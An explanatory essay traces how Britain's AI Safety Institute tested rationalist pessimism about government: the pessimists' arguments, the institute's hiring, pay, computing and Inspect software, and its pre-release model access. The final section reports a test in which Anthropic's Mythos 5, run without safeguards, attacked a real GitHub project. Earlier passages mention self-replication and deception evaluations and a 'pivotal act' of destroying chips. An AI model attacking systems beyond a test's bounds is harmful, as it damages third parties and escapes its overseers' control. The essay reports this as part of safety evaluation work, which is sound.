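# The UK AI Safety Institute as a test of rationalist pessimism about government

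## What did rationalists expect of governments before 2023?

In November 2023 the British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that studies advanced artificial intelligence. It grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced that April. Within about a year of that announcement, it had hired experienced AI researchers and was running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. It tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including some that their developers had not yet released. Many rationalists and effective altruists, whose communities had worried about AI for much longer, had expected governments to be too slow or too unskilled for such work.

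Rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong and related blogs, whose members try to reason with explicit probabilities. Effective altruists, an overlapping movement, try to find where money and work do the most good. Several of the writers discussed here worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong.

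In rationalist vocabulary, a prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence, and an update is the change in that probability after they take the evidence into account. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that Britain could build a competent AI testing body, and a 30% chance after watching it try, has updated by 20 percentage points. The incompetence prior is the expectation, before looking at a particular case, that a government will be slow, technically unskilled or badly directed. It combines doubt about state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, with doubt that governments decide on the right things.

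### Five claims inside one expectation

"Governments are incompetent" is too coarse to test. It contains at least five claims, and each has its own consequence for AI.

| Claim about governments | What follows for AI |
|---|---|
| They act too slowly | Rules and testing bodies arrive after the public is already using the models in question |
| They cannot hire or understand technical experts | Officials depend on what AI companies tell them, and their own tests are shallow |
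| They aim at the wrong target | Regulation burdens harmless work, or safety research itself, and misses the dangerous work |
| They cannot bind powerful companies | A company that dislikes a test result releases the model anyway |
| They do not learn from disasters | A serious AI accident changes little, so nobody should count on one to bring good policy |

Writers before 2023 seldom distinguished between the different pessimistic claims about government, and each tended to emphasize a different one. A government could hire excellent researchers and still have no power to stop the release of an AI model, or it could act quickly but adopt the wrong policies. Evidence about one claim is relevant to the others only to the extent that they share a cause, such as poor incentives for officials.

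### Why an official mistake can last

Yudkowsky set out the general theory in *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. His example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed had created too little money for years and had cost the country trillions of dollars in growth. When a friend asked how an amateur could claim to know better than a board of professional economists, Yudkowsky compared the bank to the stock market. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading on it, and the trade corrects the price, so obvious errors vanish quickly. Nobody outside the Bank of Japan can correct its policy like this, and its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows, so an error there can persist for years even when plenty of outsiders see it.

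Yudkowsky's conclusion was milder than the phrase "incompetence prior" suggests. He wrote that competence at the bank would have been no surprise, and "also not much of a surprise if they were incompetent". He declined to assume competence but did not confidently predict failure. A reader who took only this from the chapter would have had no reason to be surprised by a good British institute.

Later events in Japan suit the pessimists less well. Shinzo Abe campaigned on monetary policy, became prime minister and pressed the bank to change course. Under a new governor, it set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported real growth of 2.3% immediately afterwards and counted this in favour of his view. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett later disputed this evidence and argued that the error undermines a key point in the book. Whatever the policy achieved, a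 determined political leader got the bank to reverse itself after earlier Japanese governments had pushed for the same change and failed.

Medical regulation probably did more than monetary policy to make rationalists pessimistic about government. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) recalled that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also recalled that many people died of COVID-19 while vaccines went through the full sequence of trials.

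### The gain-of-function argument

The pandemic also gave the pessimists their most specific argument about AI, which concerns gain-of-function research. In this research, scientists study a virus or bacterium by giving it new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Critics think some of this work could cause the next pandemic.

In early 2021, Nate Soares of MIRI advised effective altruists to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for doing the same with AI. He reported how the practice had gone in Soares (2022), *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. A "warning shot" here is a limited disaster that makes a larger danger plain.

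1. COVID-19 was about as loud a warning as anyone could ask for, with deaths in the tens of millions and costs in the trillions of dollars.
2. Gain-of-function research is an easy thing to stop. Governments often pay for it themselves, and Soares put the force behind it at about half a dozen researchers who find it interesting and think it might help.
3. AI is far harder. Enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.
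4. Even so, advocates had won no global ban or anything equivalent. In his words, "we've been able to do approximately nothing".

He therefore expected that governments would not coordinate on AI, since they had already failed at an easier task. If a pandemic could not produce a ban, he had told people, "you're not going to get coordination in the much harder case of AI research".

The argument is aimed at people who admitted that governments were not paying attention but expected them to act in time. It is highly relevant to whether governments learn from disasters and somewhat relevant to whether they address the right problem. It is hardly relevant to whether a finance ministry will pay for machine-learning researchers or how fast a civil service can recruit them, because building a competent laboratory at home is a different task from banning an activity worldwide.

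Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that the only viable counterargument he had heard was that governments are big and diverse, so they can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the first is objectively harder. This left some hope, which he tentatively put at 10%, that governments would behave sensibly about AI. He asked for examples of governments doing well on problems that resembled AI, and suggested the year-2000 computer bug and the ban on biological weapons.

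Other readers suggested the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, the taboo on chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons for the list. One recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which would explain the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and chemical weapons and would be a bad sign for AI. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Soares's view, because many states wanted them. A commenter argued that limiting their spread must have been much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Another answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from others and had the leverage to coerce smaller states. On that account, governments succeed at hard tasks when powerful states think it is in their own interest, which may or may not be true of AI.

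A longer reply gave reasons why governments might handle AI better than they had handled pandemics. American officials already treated AI as a matter of national security. Governments already knew how to carry out some of the policies that advocates wanted, such as public spending on computing power or sanctions on rivals. Effective altruists were also new to politics and would improve with practice, as Californian housing campaigners had over about ten years.

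A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* raised a more basic objection, complaining that Soares seemed to have assumed that governments act rationally, found that they do not, and concluded that they are hopeless. Anyone who had started from ordinary political science, in which agencies are slow and interests conflict, would have been much less shocked by the response to COVID-19 and had less reason to revise their view of AI policy. This seems right, but it does not answer the comparison with the easier case, because a person can be unsurprised by a failure and still expect it to recur.

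The case Soares chose as a test has also developed since he wrote. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reported that scientists had kept the argument among themselves for years until COVID-19, and that President Trump was preparing to crack down on the research. He later issued an order. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants tighter limits, reported that officials had not produced the revised oversight policy the order required within 120 days. A second deadline, for a strategy on research without federal money, passed on 1 November 2025. The president did eventually act, about five years late, and the agencies then missed their deadlines. That weakens the claim that governments never learn from disasters but strengthens the claim that they are slow.

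### Pessimism that did not depend on incompetence

Some of the best-known arguments against relying on governments would hold even if every government were excellent. Yudkowsky made such arguments in two widely read essays of 2022, both of which Grace quotes. In the one announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI, he wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, both held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In "AGI Ruin" he argued that two years after the first organisation gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can.) He wrote that all the big players refraining together "just delays this time limit", which only a complete worldwide halt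 to progress in hardware and software would remove.

One capable government matters little by this standard. Even if a British institute were fast, expert and well directed, Yudkowsky would barely need to change his estimate of the outcome.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the most widely read rationalist blogger, worried about races too. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), he asked why people who feared AI did not fight AI companies as environmentalists fight oil companies. He answered that pressure would slow the companies that were easiest to shame, which were also the most careful, and that regulation would slow America but not China. As a hypothetical, he compared getting superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048. He added that open hostility would end an alliance in which the companies funded safety teams and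 gave them access to the latest models.

Alexander thought regulators could effectively stop an industry, and gave the European ban on genetically modified crops and American limits on nuclear power as examples. He also thought government standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, might speed up the adoption of safe products. Few other passages in these texts describe a technical agency as helpful.

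### Grace's case against giving up

In December 2022, Grace disputed this pessimism. She reported that people she knew immediately dismissed proposals to slow AI down but were enthusiastic about proposals to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, which she thought was a double standard. She argued that technologies with large economic value routinely move slowly because people worry about safety or ethics. Her examples included nuclear energy, human cloning, gene drives (a technique for spreading a gene through a wild population) and geoengineering. Several countries with very different cultures had become similarly cautious about many of these technologies without a treaty.

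She met the race argument with a small game. Two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10 units in a catastrophe. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. The payoffs to the first player are then:

- if neither builds, 0;
- if only the first player builds, −1 + ½(−10) + ½(10) = −1;
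- if only the other player builds, ½(−10) + ½(−10) = −10;
- if both build, −1 + ½(−10) + ½(0) = −6.

The best move is to copy the other player. Building is better when the other builds (−6 against −10), and abstaining is better when the other abstains (0 against −1). In an ordinary arms race, with no risk of catastrophe, building is always the better choice. Two governments that believed the risk was high could therefore both hold back without either having a reason to cheat, provided each trusted that the other believed it too. Grace admitted that she had made up the numbers, but she argued that people who called the situation a "race" had assumed an answer that depends on them. Alexander's worry about China holds only if the risk is low or the other side thinks it is.

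She was blunter about the charge that regulators are ignorant. She argued that if the aim is only to slow a broad field down, "ignorant regulators do just fine at that every day", because breaking something takes much less understanding than making it work. A reader of *We can prevent progress*, a post on the same theme, objected that slowing AI helps only if safety research does not slow down with it. Clumsy rules might slow both.

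Grace showed that governments can obstruct without expertise, but a testing institute like Britain's needs it. To find out whether a model can help someone write malicious software, officials need people who understand both the model and the software. Grace, the leading optimist of 2022, offered no counterexample to the claim that governments cannot hire or understand experts, and argued instead that the claim did not matter.

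### What people did with the prior

Rationalists reasoned that if governments were unlikely to act well, and somebody still had to solve the technical problem, the next capable volunteer should work on that problem. This reasoning sent talent towards alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Soares thought it defensible to hold that "we never needed government support anyway". He disagreed with people who believed that government support was necessary and assumed it would come.

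The most extreme plan, a "pivotal act", left governments out altogether. One careful team would build a powerful AI first and use it to stop everyone else from building one, for instance by destroying the world's advanced chips. A critic in the discussion of *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* pointed out that every state would then treat the team as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories, unless the AI could defeat all their armies. Milder versions kept the subject among specialists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a later piece in a publication on AI policy, traces the field's neglect of the public to a belief that a small group of very clever people could save the world without outside help or permission.

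The incompetence prior was strong in these communities, but plenty of members worked on policy despite it. Alexander pointed readers to the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and to a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist charity, though he joked that when he asked policy people for the plan, they told him somebody else was probably working on it. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant reported that far more people at effective altruist conferences were interested in AI policy than in pandemic policy.

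A low opinion of governments doesn't settle where effort should go, because the alternative may be even less likely to work. When Alexander told policy researchers that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than technical alignment, and he conceded the point. Kokotajlo's tentative 10% is low, but it is higher than Yudkowsky's estimate of the chances of finding a technical solution.

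Soares considered a more hopeful explanation, that governments had ignored sensible advice on pandemics because the people giving it were young and unknown, and would listen once those advisers held senior posts. He had some sympathy for this idea but doubted that such advisers have much real effect. He wrote that he would love to see the idea tested as decisively as COVID-19 had tested the hope that governments respond to warnings.

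## How did Britain build a technical institute in under a year?

From April 2023, the British government unintentionally tested the claim that governments cannot hire or understand technical experts. That June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry a few months old, had one researcher with experience of frontier models. By May 2024, its AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, had tested a model before its release and had published its testing software for anyone to use.

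Most of the evidence about that year comes from four progress reports by Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the project. He wrote them partly to recruit, and in each he invited readers to apply for a job. Outside accounts are fewer and later, and come mainly from a newspaper's visit to the institute in 2026, the regulator of civil service hiring, and a former adviser.

### A taskforce that changed its purpose

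On 24 April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data that can be used for many different tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" AI capabilities, use the technology widely in public services and lead on AI safety. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) presented the taskforce as a way to boost the country's sovereignty and competitiveness.

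A month later, on 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), covered risks from disinformation to "existential threats", and the three executives agreed to work with the Taskforce. Sunak later recalled, in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that the pace of development had surprised even the executives. The newspaper traces the institute's origin to this meeting, but the Taskforce and its £100 million already existed, so the meeting can explain at most why the Taskforce turned towards safety.

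The emphasis quickly shifted to safety. On 12 June, in the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak described the same £100 million as more money for AI safety than any other government was providing. He also announced that the three companies had promised early or priority access to their models. Six days later he appointed Hogarth, and *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as a key focus in the months before an international summit that autumn.

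Sunak counted the whole £100 million as safety spending when he compared Britain with other governments, but until November the Taskforce also had to find uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen British AI capabilities. Hogarth did not state how much he spent in any of his four reports. The £100 million is best read as an upper limit on the Taskforce's initial safety budget. The April plan gave some support to the expectation that governments would pursue the wrong goal, and the June plan gave much less.

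### From Hogarth's arrival to the summit

Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, counted time from late June. He published his first report on 7 September, after 11 weeks, and his second on 30 October, after 18. That count leaves out the two months after the April announcement, when the Taskforce had money but no permanent chair. Even with those months included, it took about half a year to get from the announcement to the institute's launch.

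In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth announced its new name, an advisory board, a director, and the first researchers and partner organisations. In the second report (2023), the taskforce claimed to have tripled the capacity of its research team in seven weeks. By then, Sunak had said in a speech on 26 October that he would put the work on a longer-term footing as an AI Safety Institute.

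The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Just before it, the government published a discussion paper on AI risks that included previously classified information. The Taskforce opened the first day with ten-minute demonstrations of four dangers: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth's third report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), lists two results of the summit besides the institute. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks, and nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release.

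The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), turned the Taskforce into AISI and left its two other jobs with the department. Donelan wrote that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The institute "is not a regulator" and would neither certify models as safe nor take responsibility for decisions to release them. Ministers promised to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money.

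Hogarth reported that by 5 February 2024 his staff had begun testing models before release. In April the British and American institutes agreed to make their testing work compatible. In May, shortly before the second summit, held in Seoul, he published the fourth report. By then the institute had a new website, plans for an office in San Francisco, a partnership with Canada and its first public test results, which covered models already on the market. Its staff had also run the secretariat for an interim scientific report on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, led the group behind that report, which included representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations.

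### The working parts

Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which was led by an investor from outside the civil service and bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Soares had taken the pandemic as proof that governments do not learn from disasters, but ministers thought this part of the response had worked.

Hogarth was an outsider of the same kind. He had founded Songkick, a concert-listings company, and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual review *State of AI* since 2018. He reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He had invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Taskforce would test. The government required him to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models, and he did. He told The New York Times that he had a mortgage, "so it wasn't a trivial decision at all". The paper put Anthropic's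 value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

The June announcement gave him the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, but the first progress report described more ordinary arrangements. DSIT's most senior official was accountable for the Taskforce's spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and appointees had to follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest. The Taskforce's staff and the people they could call on were what visibly set it apart.

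Hogarth's director, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant who knew how to get decisions made. He came from 10 Downing Street, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office. He had earlier led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and worked on the Brexit negotiations. Hogarth, who admitted that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", credited Ilott with the energy of General Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project. In his fourth report, Hogarth mentioned difficulties and bureaucracy along the way but did not specify them.

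The advisory board brought together people who seldom meet. Bengio and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, came from AI research. The members from national security were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner, represented people who would use AI at work. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and had advised on setting up the Taskforce before Hogarth arrived.

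Security officials mattered to the testing. DSIT argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A tester checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs to know which missing facts would make a difference, and governments keep many of those facts secret.

Partner organisations filled gaps while the Taskforce recruited. The first group included the security firm Trail of Bits, the research organisation RAND, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and act on their own. By the end of October there were 11 partners, including Gryphon Scientific, Faculty and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. By February 2024 there were more than 20.

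The summit set a fixed deadline. In September Hogarth wrote that it was eight weeks away and asked for more technical experts. The Taskforce had to have its demonstrations ready for the summit's first day, so it could not spend its first year planning its own structure.

### Who came, and how many

Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only researcher in June 2023, had paused his PhD in April to join DSIT at Donelan's invitation. He and Hogarth began recruiting together in July. At first Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, and he promised to hold himself accountable for that number. The *Fourth progress report* (2024) from the AI Security Institute, as it has been called since February 2025, uses a headcount instead.

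| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | not given |
| 7 September 2023 | not given | over 50 | 6 named |
| 30 October 2023 | not given | 150 | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 | over 20 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given | not given |

Total years of experience can make a small team seem more capable than it is. A professor with 15 years of experience adds as much to the total as five engineers with three years each, but she can't write as much code as five people. Only one report gives both the number of researchers and their total experience, with 23 researchers and 168 years in February 2024. If those researchers held all 168 years, they averaged more than seven years each. Geoffrey Irving, whom Hogarth introduced in the same report as one of the world's leading AI safety researchers, had eight years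 in machine learning. The team may have been very senior, or a few academics with long careers may have supplied much of the total. Hogarth may also have counted people who were only partly on the team.

Some of the people he announced had other jobs. Yarin Gal, the first research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the summit. The October report's summary lists Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on testing models for social harms, as a recruit, although she was still running her own organisation, Humane Intelligence. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment.

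The October report also mixed the Taskforce's output with its partners' output. Hogarth wrote that "our research team and partners" had published hundreds of papers at top conferences. One of his three examples, on letting the public help write rules for AI models, was the work of one partner, the Collective Intelligence Project. Using partners was a sensible way to start quickly, but their publications are poor evidence of what civil servants could do.

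Britain already had some technical capacity in 2023, mostly outside the department that needed it. In September 2023 Hogarth wrote that the department had employed one *frontier* AI researcher, and by May 2024 the word "frontier" had been dropped from the claim. Both versions count only the department's staff. The prime minister's office already had a data science team, which lent the Taskforce computing power, and GCHQ's former chief AI officer later joined the institute.

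The named recruits are better evidence than the totals, because other people can check who they are and where they worked.

| Person | Came from | First role | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Research director, September 2023 | Former research director by November 2026 |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Research planning, September 2023 | Returned to academia by February 2024 |
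| Jade Leung | OpenAI, where she led work on governance | Joined October 2023 | Chief technology officer, May 2024 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | Research director, October 2023 | Stepped back by February 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, where he led a safety team | Research director, February 2024 | Former chief scientist by November 2026 |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | Research director, February 2024 | Still research director in mid-2026 |

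Some of the less senior staff had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind. Others came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research or the Center for AI Safety, which work mainly on AI safety. Rationalists and effective altruists had been steering people into this technical field partly because they expected little from governments.

Geoffrey Irving was the clearest success. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that the Taskforce might get some good people but would probably never get someone like Irving. Seven months later, Hogarth had recruited Irving, who had led safety teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving was known for "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess claims too hard to check directly. His hiring showed that the government could recruit technical experts, whatever one makes of Hogarth's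 arithmetic.

The team kept growing after its first year. In February 2024 Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by December, but Ilott and Leung gave no headcount when they reviewed the institute's work that November. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute claimed more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026, but it may have rounded or used the figure for technical staff. About 100 technical staff is a reasonable estimate, more than three times the number in May 2024.

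### Pay

Hogarth said his hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in October 2023. The AI Security Institute's later job advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, lists the full pay scale for July 2026.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
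| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance lets a government department pay an engineer £145,000 on a base salary of £74,605. Staff receive both parts as ordinary pay, but the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base, which makes it about £21,600 a year at Level 7. The role is outside the government's normal pay framework for digital and data jobs because, according to the advert, it needs deep expertise in frontier AI.

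The institute's pay is generous by British public-sector standards but far below what AI companies offer. The New York Times reported a ceiling of £145,000, about $195,000, for everyone except senior leaders, and found that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages, which would be at least ten times the ceiling. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist who leads the institute's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, chose the institute after Harvard over a technology job in San Francisco. Some of his colleagues described their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests they intended to leave eventually.

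### Getting round the hiring rules

Money was an obstacle, and so were the hiring rules. British civil servants normally have to be hired through fair and open competition, which takes time, and the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the researchers the institute wanted were used to starting work a week after applying.

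The law lets the Commission grant exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The institute brought its problem to the Commission in 2024, and the two developed what they called "class approvals".

1. The department makes a business case. DSIT argued that its team had to work quickly towards an urgent goal and needed skills that it could not find elsewhere in government.
2. The Commission approves a class of appointments before anyone knows who will fill them. It sets conditions on the type of role and the way of hiring, including technical and behavioural interviews.
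3. The institute appoints people who meet the conditions, without asking permission for each one.
4. It reports its appointments at regular intervals, and the Commission publishes the more senior ones.

The Civil Service Commission began with a small number of posts and allowed more as the institute's reporting improved. It also raised DSIT's overall allowance for exceptions and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Its account of this partly presents its own work as a success. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom the institute reported between April and October 2025, including a head of testing, a head of alignment, a chief information security officer and several engineers. Pay Band 2 is director level in the senior civil service, so the institute was paying or grading some research engineers like officials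 who run directorates. The list leaves out anyone below that band.

All 15 have 24-month appointments. These suit people who want to work in government for a limited time, and they let the institute hire quickly without making a permanent commitment. But the institute must keep replacing its experts or renewing their appointments.

However, class approvals cannot explain the first year's hiring. The institute brought its problem to the Commission in 2024, and Hogarth already had 23 researchers in place on 5 February of that year. His reports do not describe how they entered the civil service. Some early members were academics who kept their university posts or people on secondment, and pressure from the prime minister's office may have helped bring in others.

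Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, described other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. Name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels, which departments use for fairness, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. Security clearance is slow and can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. He thought the institute had shown that a sense of mission can still attract strong technical people, but that spreading its methods across government would take more effort.

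The institute has loosened some of these rules. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Candidates for technical roles submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and then have two to four interviews. The institute has had less room to change vetting. The middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten or more. A newly arrived foreign researcher can therefore start work on a model but may wait years for access to intelligence that would make some tests more realistic.

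### Departures

Krueger and Chowdhury left within about six months, and Hogarth presented both departures as friendly. Krueger returned to his academic work and to campaigning on AI safety, and Hogarth said he would find other ways to work with Chowdhury. The institute kept its senior technical leaders longer. In mid-2026 Irving was still its chief scientist, but by late November the careers page listed him and Gal as former staff, without dates or destinations. The page also showed no open technical roles.

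The top management also changed. Ilott was still director in November 2024, but by May 2026 Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, was interim director. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a blog post of 30 November, named de Zoete and Burnikell as directors. Leung and Hogarth provided more continuity. Hogarth was still chair in May 2026, and on 23 September the government announced Leung's appointment as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

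Neither the progress reports nor the careers page gives a staff turnover rate. Losing a chief scientist after more than two years is ordinary for a research group or an AI company, but it matters more for a body whose authority depends on a few specialists, most of whom could earn far more elsewhere.

### Computing power

Hogarth wanted government researchers to have the resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Their work can require computing power for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, and for interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its answers. At first, the Taskforce relied on help from 10DS, the data science team in the prime minister's office.

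The government had set aside about £900 million in its 2023 budget for a larger supply of computing power, including a very large supercomputer and an AI Research Resource shared by British researchers. The resource's first component, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, would have thousands of graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI models. Hogarth listed the Taskforce's support for Isambard-AI among his achievements of October 2023, but the machine was still unbuilt, so it could not have been used in the summit demonstrations.

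In November DSIT gave the institute priority access to the resource. By 2026 the institute was advertising its own budget of £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing. The £1.5 billion is the value of national machines that it shares with other researchers, and priority gives it a better place in the queue.

### Inspect

The institute's most concrete early product was Inspect, a software library for building and running tests of AI models, which it released in May 2024, free for anyone to use. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset can be a list of questions with the correct answers. The solver puts each question to the model and can let it take several steps or use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The scorer marks the model's answers, sometimes by comparing them with the correct ones and sometimes by using another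 model to grade them.

When evaluators in different places write their own code, their results are hard to compare. Shared software lets a tester repeat someone else's cyber-security test on a newer model by changing the model's name and running the test again. Hogarth presented Inspect as a way for universities, companies and governments to coordinate. It also suited the institute, which had agreed to test models alongside its American counterpart.

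In the same report, he also said that the institute's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, had placed it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of general-purpose AI assistants. That ranking is easier to verify than a sum of years of experience, but it measures skill at building agents more than skill at judging whether they are dangerous.

In November 2024, Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models. They said other governments and some leading AI developers were using Inspect, but did not name them. The institute released dozens of ready-made evaluations for Inspect the same day. Inspect's code is public, so sceptical engineers can run it and judge the skill of the people who wrote it.

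## What access to unreleased AI models did the institute get, and how secure is it?

Anyone can download Inspect, but testing a model before release also requires access to it, which only the company that built it can provide. No British law requires companies to do so. The institute has relied on requests and goodwill, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each let it test models before release. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. British ministers negotiated for several weeks, and on 12 October they announced that the institute was testing the latest models.

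### What "access" can mean

NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, argued in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that the access a tester needs depends on the question. Checking whether a product discriminates unlawfully may require only its inputs and outputs, which researchers call "black box" access. Measuring the harm a malicious user could do may require much more. One contributor to the agency's consultation wanted auditors to have every advantage of a determined outsider who had obtained the model's architecture and parameters. The same contributor suggested copying the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

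| Kind of access | What testers can learn from it | Has the institute had it? |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model behaves for ordinary users, with its safeguards on | Yes, from the start |
| An interface to an unreleased model | The same, while the developer can still fix faults | Yes, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| A version without the usual safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Yes, for at least one Anthropic model |
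| The model's reasoning | How the model arrived at an action | Yes, for the same model |
| The weights | How the model works inside, and what further training would make of it | Only for models that anyone can download, as far as is publicly known |

Testers need a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do for someone who got round them. If a model refuses to write malicious software, testers learn that the safeguard worked on that request, but little about the model's ability. They also need the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get round.

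The clearest public example of this deeper access is Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes a review that the institute and Anthropic published in October 2026, after the model attacked a real software project during a cyber-security test. Anthropic said the test ran without the safeguards on its general-release models. The institute also examined the internal reasoning the model produces before answering, so it could study how the model justified the attack.

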